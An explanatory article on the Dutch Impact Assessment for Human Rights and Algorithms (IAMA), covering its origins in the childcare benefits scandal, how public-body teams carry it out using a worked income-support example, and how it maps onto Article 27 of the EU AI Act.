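# The Dutch Impact Assessment for Human Rights and Algorithms (IAMA)

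## What is the IAMA, and why was it made?

The Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes (IAMA) is a list of questions for Dutch public bodies that want to use an algorithm, for example to pick out which benefit claims an inspector should look at. A small team from the organisation discusses the questions and writes down its answers. The team must include at least a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. At the end, its members give written advice on whether the organisation should use the algorithm, and on what conditions. Utrecht University wrote the first version in 2021 for the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations, and a second version followed in February 2026. The English name is Fundamental Rights and Algorithms Impact Assessment (FRAIA).

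The advice goes to the manager or politician responsible for the subject. That person decides whether to approve the advice and whether to accept the residual risks, meaning those that remain once all planned safeguards are in place (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, version 2). The organisation can later use the completed form to account for its decisions.

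Gerards and colleagues warn users that the IAMA is "geen afvinklijstje" (not a checklist). Most of the questions have no yes-or-no answer. A team has to explain, for instance, which assumptions are hidden in a set of decision rules, or when an algorithm is accurate enough for its purpose. The team does not receive a certificate at the end. The assessment takes place inside the organisation that wants the algorithm, and no regulator approves the result. A favourable outcome gives no protection if a court or the data protection authority later finds the algorithm unlawful.

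### The childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch state pays part of what parents spend on formal childcare. About 583,000 households received this benefit when the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, the Dutch data protection authority, reported on it in July 2020. One branch of the tax authority granted, paid and reclaimed the benefit, and checked that parents followed the rules. In what the Dutch call the *toeslagenaffaire*, that branch treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, stopping their payments and reclaiming large sums, often when the parents had made only small paperwork errors or none at all.

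Parents with roots outside the Netherlands suffered most. A nursery in Almere raised an early alarm after half of its parents had lost the benefit. The tax news service Nextens reported that almost all of them were of foreign origin. A childminding agency in Eindhoven had already discovered in 2016 that the tax authority kept a spreadsheet of parents' second nationalities.

Some of the checks began with the tax authority's "risk classification model", which Amnesty International's *Xenophobe Machines* (2021) defines as an algorithmic system for assessing benefit applications by the risk that they were incorrect. The government told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that this model never determined who was entitled to the benefit. It selected cases, which staff then assessed by hand. The staff saw only a citizen service number and did not learn why the model had selected the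 case.

The selection of files could already treat people unequally, even though caseworkers who saw only a number could not themselves discriminate by origin, as the government pointed out. A caseworker who does not know why a file was selected also cannot notice when the reason is a bad one.

In this case the reason was partly nationality. From March 2016 at the latest until October 2018, the tax authority processed applicants' nationality for an indicator in the model. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens judged this discriminatory and fined the Minister of Finance €2.75 million for this and other unlawful uses of nationality data. In a later letter to the Tweede Kamer, the government named two indicators through which nationality entered the model. The first was whether the applicant was Dutch. The second was the age of the applicant's citizen service number, which acted as a stand-in, or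 proxy, for nationality because people who moved to the Netherlands as adults got the number later in life than people born there.

Managers shut the model down for good in July 2020 because it did not comply with EU privacy law. That law already required a written assessment of risky data processing, and the government conceded to the Tweede Kamer that the assessment of this model had described the privacy risks inadequately. The managers adopted a final assessment in March 2021, eight months after the shutdown. So the lack of further assessment instruments was only part of the problem, because the tax authority had not properly used one that already existed.

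How much of the scandal can be blamed on an algorithm is disputed. Amnesty concentrated on the algorithms. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (2022) answered that many factors had led to the affair, and the remedies it listed also dealt with harsh official decisions and citizens' access to the law. Still, the tax authority was not the only agency to have trouble with risk selection. Eindhoven University of Technology's *Algoritmes en Discriminatie* (2026) also describes a case at the student finance agency DUO, which disproportionately often checked students with a non-European migration background when it reviewed grants for students living away from home.

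### From a legal study to a commission

Iris Muis, who co-wrote the IAMA, told Utrecht University's Centre for Digital Humanities that the government needed a better view of its own algorithms, and gave the benefits scandal as the example. She said this need led the ministry to put out a general request for an AI impact assessment in 2020. Four people in Utrecht wrote a proposal together, and the ministry chose it.

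According to the ministry's own papers, the work began somewhat earlier. In 2018 the ministry commissioned a legal study of algorithms and fundamental rights from Utrecht University. The following year the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (2019) complained in a policy letter that current ideas about "human-centred" AI were so abstract that developers could hardly build concrete rights into a design. On 1 July 2020, parliament debated institutional racism and asked the government to find out how risk profiles contribute to ethnic profiling. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (2020) replied eight days later that it was already developing a human rights impact assessment as part of the 2019 policy and expected to have one early in 2021. The scandal made the plan urgent and gave it its standard example, but the plan grew out of work the ministry had already begun.

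Janneke Gerards, Mirko Tobias Schäfer, Arthur Vankan and Iris Muis wrote version 1. Gerards, a professor of fundamental rights law, had worked on the 2018 study. In *Algoritme-gedreven technologieën en grondrechten*, Vetzo and Gerards (2019) explained that until then there had been no systematic legal study, focused on the Netherlands, of how algorithm-driven technologies affect rights other than informational privacy and data protection. They sorted the affected rights into four clusters, and the IAMA's overview of rights still has four: rights tied to the person, freedoms, equality rights and procedural rights.

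The other three had more practical backgrounds. Schäfer had co-founded the Utrecht Data School, a research and teaching group that works for outside partners, many of whom want a guide or workshop they can use immediately. Muis, who had studied law and then conflict studies and human rights, also worked there, and Vankan was a consultant on digital technology. In 2015 the Data School had made DEDA, the Ethical Data Assistant, a tool for addressing ethical questions about data projects. Muis told the Centre for Digital Humanities that work on the IAMA went quickly because of this experience. The team spent four months testing a prototype with a number of government organisations. The consultancy Dialogic says in *Development Impact Assessment Human Rights and Algorithms* (2022) that it also worked on the IAMA with the university, though the IAMA's title page lists only the four individuals.

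In June 2021 the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations (2021) told parliament that it expected the finished IAMA at the end of that month. It presented the IAMA as one of three non-binding aids, alongside a guide for preventing discrimination in AI systems and a code for good digital government. Officials already had many such codes and guidelines, and version 1 was partly meant to organize them. In Utrecht University's *IAMA makes careful decision about deployment of algorithms possible*, Muis describes it as an overarching structure for all the existing Dutch frameworks, so that a team can go through them one by one.

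The English translation, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations' *Impact Assessment Fundamental rights and algorithms* (2022), dates from March 2022 and runs to 99 pages because it has long explanations between the questions. Version 2 appeared in February 2026. Gerards, Muis and Vankan wrote it with Max Boiten and Julia Straatman, first author of a 2024 report on fifteen IAMAs in practice. They shortened the questionnaire to 52 pages and moved the explanations to a separate guidance document. According to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), a notice on a Dutch government site, the revision drew on feedback from users and brought the questions into line with the EU's AI Act. Organisations that completed version 1 do not have to repeat the assessment.

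### Algorithms, rights and the public register

The IAMA covers a wide range of algorithms. Gerards, Muis and colleagues (2026), in *Toelichtingsdocument Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes*, the guidance to version 2, cite the Netherlands Court of Audit's definition of an algorithm as a set of rules and instructions that a computer follows automatically when it calculates the answer to a problem or question. They give the example of fraud detection, where an expert can write a rule that flags any file with more than three errors in the past year's paperwork, or a computer can learn from old cases of fraud and non-fraud which characteristics seem to go together with fraud. A team can put either algorithm through an IAMA. It would examine the expert's reasons for choosing three errors in the first, and the old cases and what the computer could have learned from them in the second.

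The AI Act is narrower because it applies only to AI systems, and Gerards and colleagues read its definition of these as centred on learning from data. It sets strict requirements for high-risk AI systems, the uses that lawmakers considered most likely to affect people's fundamental rights. The hand-written fraud rule would probably fall outside the Act, even though it could do as much damage to a wrongly flagged family as an AI system could.

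For this reason the Dutch government has a second category, the impactful algorithm. An algorithm is impactful if it has direct legal effects for people or organisations, or if it influences how the government categorises a person or group. The second criterion matters for cases like the tax authority's risk model. According to the government, the model made no decisions, so one could argue that it had no direct legal effect, but it did sort parents into those whom staff would check and those whom they would not. Gerards and colleagues intend the IAMA for both impactful algorithms and high-risk AI systems.

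The definition of an impactful algorithm comes from the manual for the Algorithm Register, a public website where government bodies describe the algorithms they use. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations set out its plans for a national register in 2022. It wanted citizens to be able to find out how the government uses algorithms, above all when they face a decision that an algorithm produced. Amsterdam, Rotterdam and Utrecht already had their own registers, and the ministry built on their experience.

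The IAMA's Dutch title uses the term human rights (*mensenrechten*), while the text mostly uses fundamental rights (*grondrechten*). The two largely overlap. Lawyers usually use "human rights" to mean the rights that international treaties guarantee to every person. "Fundamental rights" is more convenient for a public body because it also covers rights under the constitution and EU law, and because organisations can invoke some of these rights too. For example, a newspaper can invoke freedom of expression, and a company can invoke the right to a fair trial.

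### Why a data protection assessment is not enough

The written assessment that the tax authority had neglected is a data protection impact assessment (DPIA). EU privacy law requires one when an organisation plans to process personal data in a way that poses a high risk to people. Many algorithms that need an IAMA also need a DPIA, so an official might reasonably wonder why one form is not enough.

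The parking scan car, which appears in Data School's booklet about the IAMA, *Algoritmes in Actie* (2026), illustrates the difference. The car drives through the streets, reads number plates with cameras and checks whether the owners have paid for parking, but it cannot understand the context of what it records. If a driver stops for a few minutes to unload a washing machine, which requires no parking fee, a warden on foot would see the open doors and walk on. The scan car registers a plate without a payment, and the city issues a fine. A DPIA can find no problem here, because the plate and time are correct, the file is secure, and the city deletes it when it should. The harm comes from the city's decision to issue fines based on the car's output without having anyone look at the scene first.

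In an IAMA, the team assesses the whole process around the algorithm, including its purpose, the role of staff and the decisions that follow from the output. Gerards and colleagues also tell teams to include problems that predate the algorithm, so an organisation cannot set aside an old unfairness in its procedures just because the algorithm did not cause it.

The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations concluded in its translation of version 1 that a DPIA is narrower than the IAMA and cannot replace it. A DPIA starts from the processing of personal data, and it is not required where an algorithm uses none. But the ministry has also told parliament that a DPIA includes a test for discrimination, and a conscientious team might well bring up the washing machine while filling one in.

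The IAMA and the DPIA overlap, so a team can copy answers from one to the other, such as the description of what the algorithm is for. In January 2023, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations issued a guide to doing both together. In *Bijlage bij Kamerbrief beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie*, an annex to a 2026 letter to parliament, the ministry announced an update of that guide and an online form for the IAMA. It wants to merge this form with the DPIA form where possible so that public bodies do not have to do the same work twice.

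## How does a team carry out an IAMA and reach its advice?

Version 1 has four parts: Why, What, How and Fundamental rights. The team answers eight questions under Why about its reasons for wanting an algorithm, 23 under What about the data and the algorithm, and 19 under How about the decisions that staff base on the output. Fundamental rights has seven questions, which the team answers for every right that the algorithm may affect, according to the translation by the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations.

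Version 2 keeps this order and adds a fifth part, in which the team weighs everything up and writes its advice. It has fewer pages but more numbered questions, with 68 before the closing part, compared with 57 in version 1. Most teams can skip some of these, because hand-written rules and trained models have separate questions, and because much of part 4 is unnecessary if existing law settles the matter.

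To see how the parts work together, suppose a municipality pays income support to 10,000 households. Some of the files contain errors, and the municipality wants a model that selects files for staff to check.

### The team and its sessions

Gerards and colleagues recommend a group of four to seven people who meet in person. The project leader, data scientist and lawyer form the core, and the lawyer must have time to research fundamental rights. In the example, the team would also want a caseworker who knows what errors in these files look like. At least two members should understand the technology well enough to question it, so that the others do not have to rely on one expert. Interest groups or residents can join the sessions or give their views separately. The chair should have no stake in the project.

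The work takes several meetings. A team might spend two hours on parts 1 and 2, and two more on part 3 and the opening questions of part 4. The lawyer then looks up the relevant law, and the group meets for a final hour to finish part 4 and write the advice. In their guidance, Gerards and colleagues suggest leaving a week or two between sessions and advise against doing everything in one day. One member types the answers on a screen everyone can see, so the group can approve each answer before moving on. If nobody can answer a question, the team turns it into an action point and assigns it to someone.

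Five hours for 68 questions would leave less than five minutes for each, so a lot depends on preparation. The team may copy text from existing documents after checking it. Gerards and colleagues warn that a team will soon get stuck if nobody has clearly documented what the algorithm is for and roughly how it works. They also want the assessment done while the organisation can still change the design, rather than right before a delivery deadline.

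### Parts 1 to 3: purpose, data and use

In Part 1, the team first describes the problem and the aim. The aim has to be concrete because the team will later judge the algorithm against it. "Protecting national security" is too vague on its own, so a team should add something like mapping the indicators of terrorism risk at certain locations. The invented municipality could aim to find at least half of the files with errors by checking no more than 500 files. The team also lists up to six public values that the algorithm may benefit and up to six that it may harm.

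Part 1 can already end the project in three ways:

- The algorithm is an AI system that the AI Act prohibits, such as one that causes harm by deliberately manipulating people. The organisation may not use it, and the team can stop there.
- The algorithm will affect people's lives or freedom, but no law clearly describes the public task it serves. The organisation may not use it in that case either. An algorithm that serves only internal processes and has no direct impact on people does not need such a law.
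- The organisation cannot make clear who is responsible for what. Gerards and colleagues rule out using the algorithm here too.

Version 2 is more lenient than version 1 about the legal basis. Under version 1, the lawyer had to find a law that clearly allowed the use of an algorithm and made this use foreseeable. Version 2 requires only a law that clearly describes the task or process in which the organisation uses the algorithm. A law that requires the municipality to check income support would probably be enough, even if it does not mention algorithms.

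The team must also sketch an exit plan, in case the algorithm turns out to be unwanted or unnecessary. The plan is meant for projects on which an organisation has spent so much that it feels unable to turn back.

Part 2 covers the technology. A team that has no idea yet what type of algorithm it wants should pause here until it has at least a few options. For hand-written rules, the team examines who wrote them and what assumptions they made. For a trained model, it examines the training data, including whether they resemble the cases the model will be used on. If a system combines several algorithms, the team answers part 2 for each of them, starting with the one closest to the final result.

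Bias can enter through a measure that looks sensible. Gerards and colleagues describe an organisation that uses interruptions in people's careers to estimate their risk of becoming unfit for work. Women would get higher risk scores because, for instance, they take longer leave when they have children.

The team then decides how to measure quality and what level is good enough. Suppose that 200 of the municipality's 10,000 files contain errors, and that in a test the model flags 500 files, of which 120 really do contain one:

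| | Error in the file | No error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 120 | 380 | 500 |
| Not flagged | 80 | 9,420 | 9,500 |
| Total | 200 | 9,800 | 10,000 |

The model finds 60% of the errors, so it meets the municipality's aim. It also does much better than chance, since the 500 files it flags include 120 with errors, while a random sample of 500 would include about 10. But it wrongly flags 380 people and misses 80 errors. The simplest measure of accuracy, the share of all files sorted correctly, barely reflects these mistakes. The model scores 95.4%, while a useless model that never flagged anything would score 98%.

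Gerards and colleagues therefore tell teams to consider each kind of error and its consequences separately. Teams should do this before launch, because staff may never notice some errors afterwards. A caseworker who opens only flagged files will not see the 80 the model missed.

Part 3 covers what the municipality does with a flag, which determines how the 380 wrong flags affect people. The team describes the whole process, including whether an employee can depart from the algorithm's output. A purely symbolic human role is not enough. Employees and affected people both need an easy way to report problems. The team also considers whether affected people have a say in the plans and can opt out, and whether the organisation might start using the algorithm for other purposes.

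The team also considers side effects on other procedures here. When Dutch cities introduced parking scan cars, the cars could not recognise a disabled parking card behind the windscreen. Cities solved this with databases in which card holders must register their number plates, but each municipality has its own. Disabled people who drive to several towns therefore had extra paperwork, which Gerards and colleagues describe as a burden the municipality shifted onto them.

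### Part 4: is the infringement justified?

In part 4, the team brainstorms all the rights that the algorithm might harm or help, then narrows the list to those it will realistically affect. Three are almost always relevant: equal treatment, the protection of personal data, and procedural rights together with good administration. As a rule of thumb, the team adds one or two others that fit the policy area. For the municipality, an obvious addition is the right to social security.

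The lawyer does most of the next step, which is to find out whether specific laws or court rulings already determine what is allowed. The lawyer always checks the AI Act, data protection law and equal treatment law. If the organisation needs a DPIA, the team interrupts the IAMA, carries out the DPIA and copies its main answers into the IAMA. Which other laws the lawyer checks depends on the subject. For an algorithm that helps to set the amount of a fine, Gerards and colleagues expect criminal procedure and administrative law to be enough to judge whether it protects procedural rights. For one that helps to set energy prices, they note that the Energy Act has relevant provisions but does not cover fundamental rights in much detail.

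If the law gives a clear and complete answer, the team goes straight to part 5. Checking the law first makes sense because lawmakers and courts have already weighed many of these conflicts, and a project team should not weigh them again. If the specific laws leave a gap, the general right in the constitution or a treaty still applies, and the team must judge for itself whether the infringement is justified.

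The team starts by rating how serious the infringement is, based on the importance of the aspect of the right at stake and the extent of the restriction. Importance varies because rights are broad; privacy, for example, covers both a person's sexual identity and their choice of route to work. An aspect is more important the closer it is to the reason the right exists, which for privacy is autonomy and human dignity. The extent of the restriction depends on how much of the right people can still exercise and whether the damage is permanent or easy to correct.

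The team considers how far-reaching the restriction is and how close the affected aspect is to the core of the right, then agrees on "light", "medium" or "serious" without calculating a score. A far-reaching restriction of something close to the core is serious, and a small restriction of something marginal is light. If an important aspect is restricted only a little, or a minor one is restricted a lot, the result will often be medium. Version 1 used green, yellow and red for the same three levels.

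Gerards and colleagues illustrate the extremes with two algorithms. An app that suggests a quieter cycle route through the city centre is a light infringement, because it influences people's choices only slightly and they can ignore it. An algorithm that uses data on sexual behaviour to decide who may give blood is a serious infringement, because the data are intimate and a rejected donor has no other way to donate. In the second case, the importance rating depends heavily on how the affected right is described. Gerards and colleagues say that being able to give blood could count as a right of medium importance, and they rate the right at stake as "important" only because the algorithm also touches on sexual identity.

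In the municipality's case, the rating depends on what happens after a flag, which the team described in part 3. If an employee phones to ask about a missing payslip, the team could reasonably rate the infringement as medium or even light. Income support is important to the people who receive it, but the call does not take any money away and they can clear up a mistake at once. If a flag instead stops the payments until someone has investigated, the infringement is serious. With the same model and the same 500 flags, 380 households whose files were in order would lose the money they need for rent and food.

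The rating determines how strict the team must be in the next two tests. The first tests effectiveness, meaning how certain it is that the algorithm will achieve its aim. The team can accept a lot of uncertainty if the infringement is light, but it needs thorough research if the infringement is serious, and a large number of wrong flags can then be reason enough to abandon the algorithm. If the team concludes that using the algorithm is not reasonable given its expected effectiveness and the seriousness of the infringement, it must stop part 4 and go "terug naar de tekentafel" (back to the drawing board).

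The municipality's model would probably pass this test if staff only make phone calls, since about one call in four would uncover a real error. It should fail if the municipality stops payments, because three out of four affected households would have done nothing wrong. The municipality could then redesign the process, for example by having a caseworker examine each flagged file before anyone stops a payment. The team would then have to rate the infringement again, even though the model stayed the same.

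The other test is necessity, which includes subsidiarity. The team checks whether it could reach the same aim in a way that does less harm to the right. In the blood donor case, a questionnaire about sexual behaviour would be about as intrusive as the algorithm, so neither is better from the perspective of rights. A reliable laboratory test would be better, even if it cost somewhat more. The municipality might consider a simpler application form that leads to fewer errors. If a realistic and less harmful alternative exists, an algorithm that seriously infringes a right is not necessary.

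The team also considers changes to the algorithm or to how staff use it, and records the remaining risks. Then it decides again whether using the algorithm is reasonable, this time considering the alternatives and possible changes. If not, it must again stop and rework its plan.

This sliding scale is sensible, because it would be unreasonable to demand the same research for a cycling app as for stopping someone's income support. It also makes the rating the most important judgement in part 4. A team that chooses "medium" when "serious" would be more accurate makes both tests easier for its own organisation to pass. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations acknowledged in its translation of version 1 that there is no objectively right rating, and told teams to explain their choice so that others can understand it.

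### When a postcode stands in for origin

Suppose the municipality's model uses postcodes, and people with a migration background are concentrated in the neighbourhoods it flags most often. Dutch equal treatment law does not always apply when the government acts unilaterally, for instance when it imposes a fine, but the ban on discrimination by race or ethnicity does cover social security decisions. The lawyer therefore has to apply that ban before the team rates anything.

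If the model used origin itself, that would be direct discrimination under the law, which can almost never be justified. A postcode is apparently neutral, so using it would be indirect discrimination if it put people of a certain origin at a particular disadvantage. The municipality may then still try to justify using the postcode by showing that this serves a legitimate aim and is suitable and necessary for achieving it.

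*Toetsingskader Risicoprofilering* (2025), the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights' framework for assessing risk profiles, lists the evidence that an organisation needs. This includes data on how effective the profile is compared with random checks, and information about the harm to the people checked and to their ethnic groups. The municipality can provide the comparison, since its model finds 120 errors where a random sample would find about 10. But this figure supports the model as a whole and doesn't justify using the postcode. If the model still found 115 errors without the postcode, the municipality would be putting certain neighbourhoods under extra suspicion to find five more errors, which would be hard to call necessary. The municipality would also have to find out who the 380 wrongly flagged people are and how the checks affect them.

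If the legislation does not fully settle the matter, the team continues with the rating, but the fact that a flag leads only to a phone call no longer lowers the rating much. According to Gerards and colleagues, unequal treatment based directly or indirectly on a protected characteristic such as race is almost always serious, whatever other interests are involved. The municipality would still need very weighty reasons to justify it.

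Version 1 contains an invented case of the same kind, in which an algorithm predicts social security fraud and indirectly disadvantages people by national origin. The algorithm gets a red code for discrimination, and the conclusion is "No", even with measures to limit the harm. It gets a green code for the right to an effective remedy, because people can still challenge the decision in the usual way.

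### Part 5: the advice

In part 5 the team imagines a pair of scales, with the interests that the algorithm serves, such as the municipality's aim of finding errors, on one side and the interests that it harms on the other. The harms include the infringements from part 4 and wider effects on society or the environment. Savings and costs for the organisation count too. In version 1 this weighing was the last of the seven steps on fundamental rights. Gerards and colleagues moved it to the end of the assessment, which lets teams also weigh important interests that are not fundamental rights.

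The IAMA acknowledges that nobody can weigh these interests in a fully rational way, because efficiency, privacy and environmental damage have no common measure. The team can still make its reasoning visible by writing down how concrete and weighty each interest is, how likely the algorithm is to deliver the benefits, and whether the organisation needs the algorithm to achieve them. The IAMA has no matching question about how likely the harms are, but a team can address this when it describes how concrete they are.

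The team must then explain in its advice whether and why using the algorithm would strike a reasonable balance. In this case, the team could advise the municipality to leave postcodes out of the model, use it only to select people for a phone call, and require a caseworker to examine the file before any payment stops. The list of residual risks would include the 80 errors that the model misses and the people who get an unnecessary call. The responsible manager or politician must go through this list and consciously accept or reject the risks.

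If the outcome is negative, the organisation can add safeguards or choose an alternative, and the team then goes through the process again. The IAMA is successfully completed only when the team has answered all the questions sufficiently and the assessment of fundamental rights is positive.

### Chatbots and other general-purpose AI

Much of this assumes that the team knows what the algorithm is for and how its makers built it. The first assumption is often wrong for general-purpose AI. A civil servant can use the same chatbot to summarise a report, draft a letter or judge an application. It is hard to say whether such a system is effective or necessary when it has no fixed aim.

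Gerards and colleagues advise teams to define concrete uses, each with its own aim, before they begin. For example, a municipality could assess the use of a chatbot to draft letters to benefit recipients. The team should also discuss how to keep staff from using the chatbot for other things, because the assessment covers only the uses the team has described. If a caseworker starts asking the chatbot which applicants seem unreliable, the favourable advice about letters does not apply to that use.

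Part 2 is harder to complete for generative AI, which produces text, images or video. Public bodies usually buy a finished model from an outside supplier and often cannot find out which data it was trained on. Nobody can trace how the model arrives at a particular answer. The team can request documentation or invite the supplier to the part 2 session, but will rarely be able to answer the questions about training data properly.

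Gerards and colleagues tell teams to assume that the model is biased and to focus on its output. An image generator may, for instance, show nurses as women and builders as men. For a chatbot, the team can mark answers as right or wrong, or as helpful or unhelpful, and then count the errors as it would for any other algorithm. This approach is reasonable, but it reveals only the biases that appear in the situations the team thinks to test. A large language model whose training data are unknown therefore always carries some risk of bias, and the responsible official has to decide whether to accept that risk.

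## Are public bodies obliged to carry one out?

In 2022 the Tweede Kamer asked the government to make the IAMA compulsory. The government reached an agreement within central government and recommended the IAMA to other public bodies. At the end of 2025 it was still considering whether to go further. From 2 December 2027, Article 27 of the EU AI Act will require public bodies to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment (FRIA) before they use certain high-risk AI systems. The IAMA is one way to do this.

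### What parliament asked for

In March 2022, less than a year after version 1 appeared, Tweede Kamer members Bouchallikh and Dekker-Abdulaziz proposed a motion to make the assessment mandatory before the use of any algorithm that evaluates people or makes decisions about them (*Motie van de leden Bouchallikh en Dekker-Abdulaziz*, 2022). They argued that an obligation could help prevent the misuse of algorithms. They also asked the government to require publication wherever possible. The chamber adopted the motion on 5 April.

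The Dutch parliament's vote on these assessments gave no public body a new legal duty, because it was on a motion, which is a request from one chamber to the government. ECNL's *Netherlands sets precedent for human rights safeguards in use of AI* (2022), an article by a European campaign group, was too optimistic in announcing that parliament had agreed to make the assessments mandatory. Ministers often do what an adopted motion asks, but they can refuse, and the chamber can then only apply political pressure. To place a legal duty on municipalities or benefit agencies, the government and both chambers would have to pass an act, or ministers would have to issue rules under an existing one.

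A law that followed the motion closely would have covered hand-written rules as well as trained models. Because the motion mentioned evaluations as well as decisions, the law would also have covered the tax authority's risk classification model, which, according to the government, never made decisions. ECNL wanted the government to define "evaluations and decisions" broadly enough to include those about groups. It also wanted an assessment to be required whether or not an algorithm was considered high-risk, and the findings always to be published, with some room for confidentiality.

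A later, narrower motion by Dekker-Abdulaziz asked central government to enter all its new high-risk algorithms in the national Algorithm Register and put them through an IAMA. It did not cover municipalities or older algorithms. The Dutch IT news site Computable reported that a large majority of the Tweede Kamer supported it, shortly before the ministry launched the register. Dekker-Abdulaziz complained that the government had developed both instruments but hardly used them. The motion also depended on the term "high-risk", which officials found hard to apply. As late as 2024, *FRAIA*, a set of slides by Muis about the IAMA, listed the definition of a high-risk algorithm among the challenges of putting the IAMA into practice.

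### What the government did

In a December 2025 letter to the Dutch Senate (Eerste Kamer), *Grip op algoritmische besluitvorming bij de overheid*, the Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations explained that central government had agreed in 2022 to examine the effect on human rights whenever it used a new high-risk AI system. The agreement anticipated the duties in the AI Act. Organisations could use the IAMA or a comparable instrument, such as the AI Impact Assessment from the Ministry of Infrastructure and Water Management.

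The agreement fell well short of the first motion. It does not bind municipalities, and a ministry can leave out any algorithm that is not AI or that it was already using. A ministry that ignores the agreement may have to explain why to parliament, but ignoring it does not break the law. Someone treated unfairly because of an algorithm would have to rely on other rules, such as those on equal treatment or data protection.

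During a Senate debate on 21 March 2023, the government promised more broadly that public bodies would carry out human rights assessments of their AI, repeat them and publish them. Repetition matters because an algorithm can start to work differently when the data change, and staff may gradually use it for other things.

Almost three years later, the ministry was still relying on persuasion to keep this promise. The state secretary wrote in the December 2025 letter that public bodies were responsible for assessing the effect of algorithms on fundamental rights. The ministry recommended the IAMA in its Algorithm Framework, an online guide for government bodies, and encouraged them to publish the results in the Algorithm Register. It was also exploring whether to make an assessment "meer bindend" (more binding) for specific types of algorithms, but first had to discuss this with other ministries,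 executive agencies, and local and regional governments. The state secretary promised to tell the Senate before the end of 2026 whether this would happen.

That deadline is now less than four weeks away. The Ministry of the Interior and Kingdom Relations discussed the subject again in its 2026 annex on automated risk selection, which came out after version 2, but announced no decision there. It said it would distribute the new version and stress that it is important to assess both high-risk AI systems and impactful algorithms, to repeat the assessments and to publish them.

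According to the same annex, the law requires a DPIA from any organisation that processes personal data for automated risk selection. The ministry considers it good practice to review the DPIA every three years, even if the processing has not changed. A public body that wants a model like the tax authority's therefore has a legal duty to assess the privacy risks, but the assessment of other fundamental rights still depends on agreements and recommendations.

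### When the EU duty starts

The AI Act will require an assessment from 2 December 2027. The December 2025 letter gave the date as 3 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed the duty. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, less than a week before the rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply.

Lawmakers said the main reasons for the delay were that the technical standards for high-risk AI and the national supervisors were both late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published the first of these standards, on quality management for AI suppliers, in October 2026 and were still developing the rest.

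These reasons are more convincing for suppliers than for public bodies. A municipality does not need a technical standard to describe which employees will look at a flagged file. But it does need the supplier to tell it what the system can and cannot do, and the omnibus postponed the supplier's duties to the same date. In the meantime, the 2022 agreement has to cover a period sixteen months longer than the government expected.

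If a supplier put a type of AI system on the market before the rules start, customers can generally keep buying and using it without extra requirements, as long as the supplier does not significantly change its design. For AI systems that public bodies already use, Europa Decentraal's *Impactanalyse AI Verordening* (2025), written for Dutch provinces and water boards before the omnibus, gives 2 August 2030 as the end of the transition period. It is unclear what a public body would then have to do about the FRIA, because Article 27 applies to the first use of a system, and these systems will have been running for years.

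### Which organisations and systems Article 27 covers

Article 27 of the AI Act applies to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, and not to the providers that develop and supply it. Three groups of deployers have to carry out a FRIA:

- Public bodies that use a high-risk AI system from the list in Annex III of the Act. The list includes uses in education, recruitment, policing, migration and social benefits. Article 27 makes an exception for critical infrastructure, such as road traffic and the water supply.
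- Private organisations that provide public services, for the same systems.
- Any organisation, including a bank or insurer, that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness or to assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance.

The municipality that wants to select income support files would probably fall into the first group if it used a trained model. Annex III includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate whether people are entitled to essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. The municipality might object that its model only selects files and that staff decide on the benefit, much as the government argued about the tax authority's model. That argument is risky, because the selection is part of checking whether people receive the right amount.

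Some systems on the list are also exempt from the high-risk category if the provider concludes that they do not pose a significant risk. The provider has to document this conclusion before it sells the system, and the supervisor can ask to see it. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so it would not apply to a municipality's model that uses personal characteristics to estimate who is likely to have made an error.

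A hand-written rule would probably not count as an AI system, so a municipality that used one instead would not have to carry out a FRIA.

### How the IAMA matches Article 27

A FRIA has six elements, labelled (a) to (f) in Article 27. In version 2, Gerards and colleagues put an icon next to the questions that correspond to these elements, and they explain the connection in their guidance. The table shows where each element belongs and what the municipality might write.

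| Element of the FRIA | Section of version 2 | Possible answer from the municipality |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The process in which the organisation will use the system, in line with its intended purpose | 1.1 and 3.1 | The model selects files. A caseworker reads each one before phoning the household. |
| (b) How long and how often the organisation will use it | 3.1 | Once a year, for three years. |
| (c) The people and groups it is likely to affect | 3.5 | 10,000 households on income support, including people who find official letters hard to read. |
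| (d) The specific risks of harm to them | 3.5 | About 380 households get an unnecessary call each time, and some may be afraid of losing their income. |
| (e) How people will oversee the system | 3.2 and 3.4 | The caseworker can dismiss any flag. |
| (f) What the organisation will do if the risks become reality, including internal governance and complaints | 3.4 | A named manager can switch off the model. Households can complain to a contact point. |

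Some of these answers need more than the table shows. For (a), Gerards and colleagues want the team to show how the process keeps staff from using the system for anything but its intended purpose. For (d), the team must consider the information the provider has disclosed about the system, and for (e), it must follow the provider's instructions for use. Under the guidance, teams without these instructions should therefore request them.

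All six elements fit into parts 1 and 3 of the IAMA. None corresponds to part 4, in which the team judges whether an infringement of a right is justified. Suppose the municipality stopped payments as soon as the model flagged a file. If it recorded that 380 households would wrongly lose their income, named the responsible manager and described the complaints procedure, it would have covered every element. Article 27 does not explicitly require it to decide whether this harm is acceptable. The constitution, human rights treaties and other EU law still limit what the municipality may do, but it could complete the FRIA without checking its plan against them.

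While the AI Act was still under negotiation, Schäfer and Muis, who co-wrote the IAMA, presented it at a Greens/EFA event in the European Parliament as inspiration for the assessment that the Act was likely to include. Utrecht University's *Utrecht Data School was invited to the European Parliament to talk about FRAIA* reports that the Dutch member Kim van Sparrentak had invited them and that Alexandra van Huffelen, the Dutch state secretary for digitalisation, also spoke.

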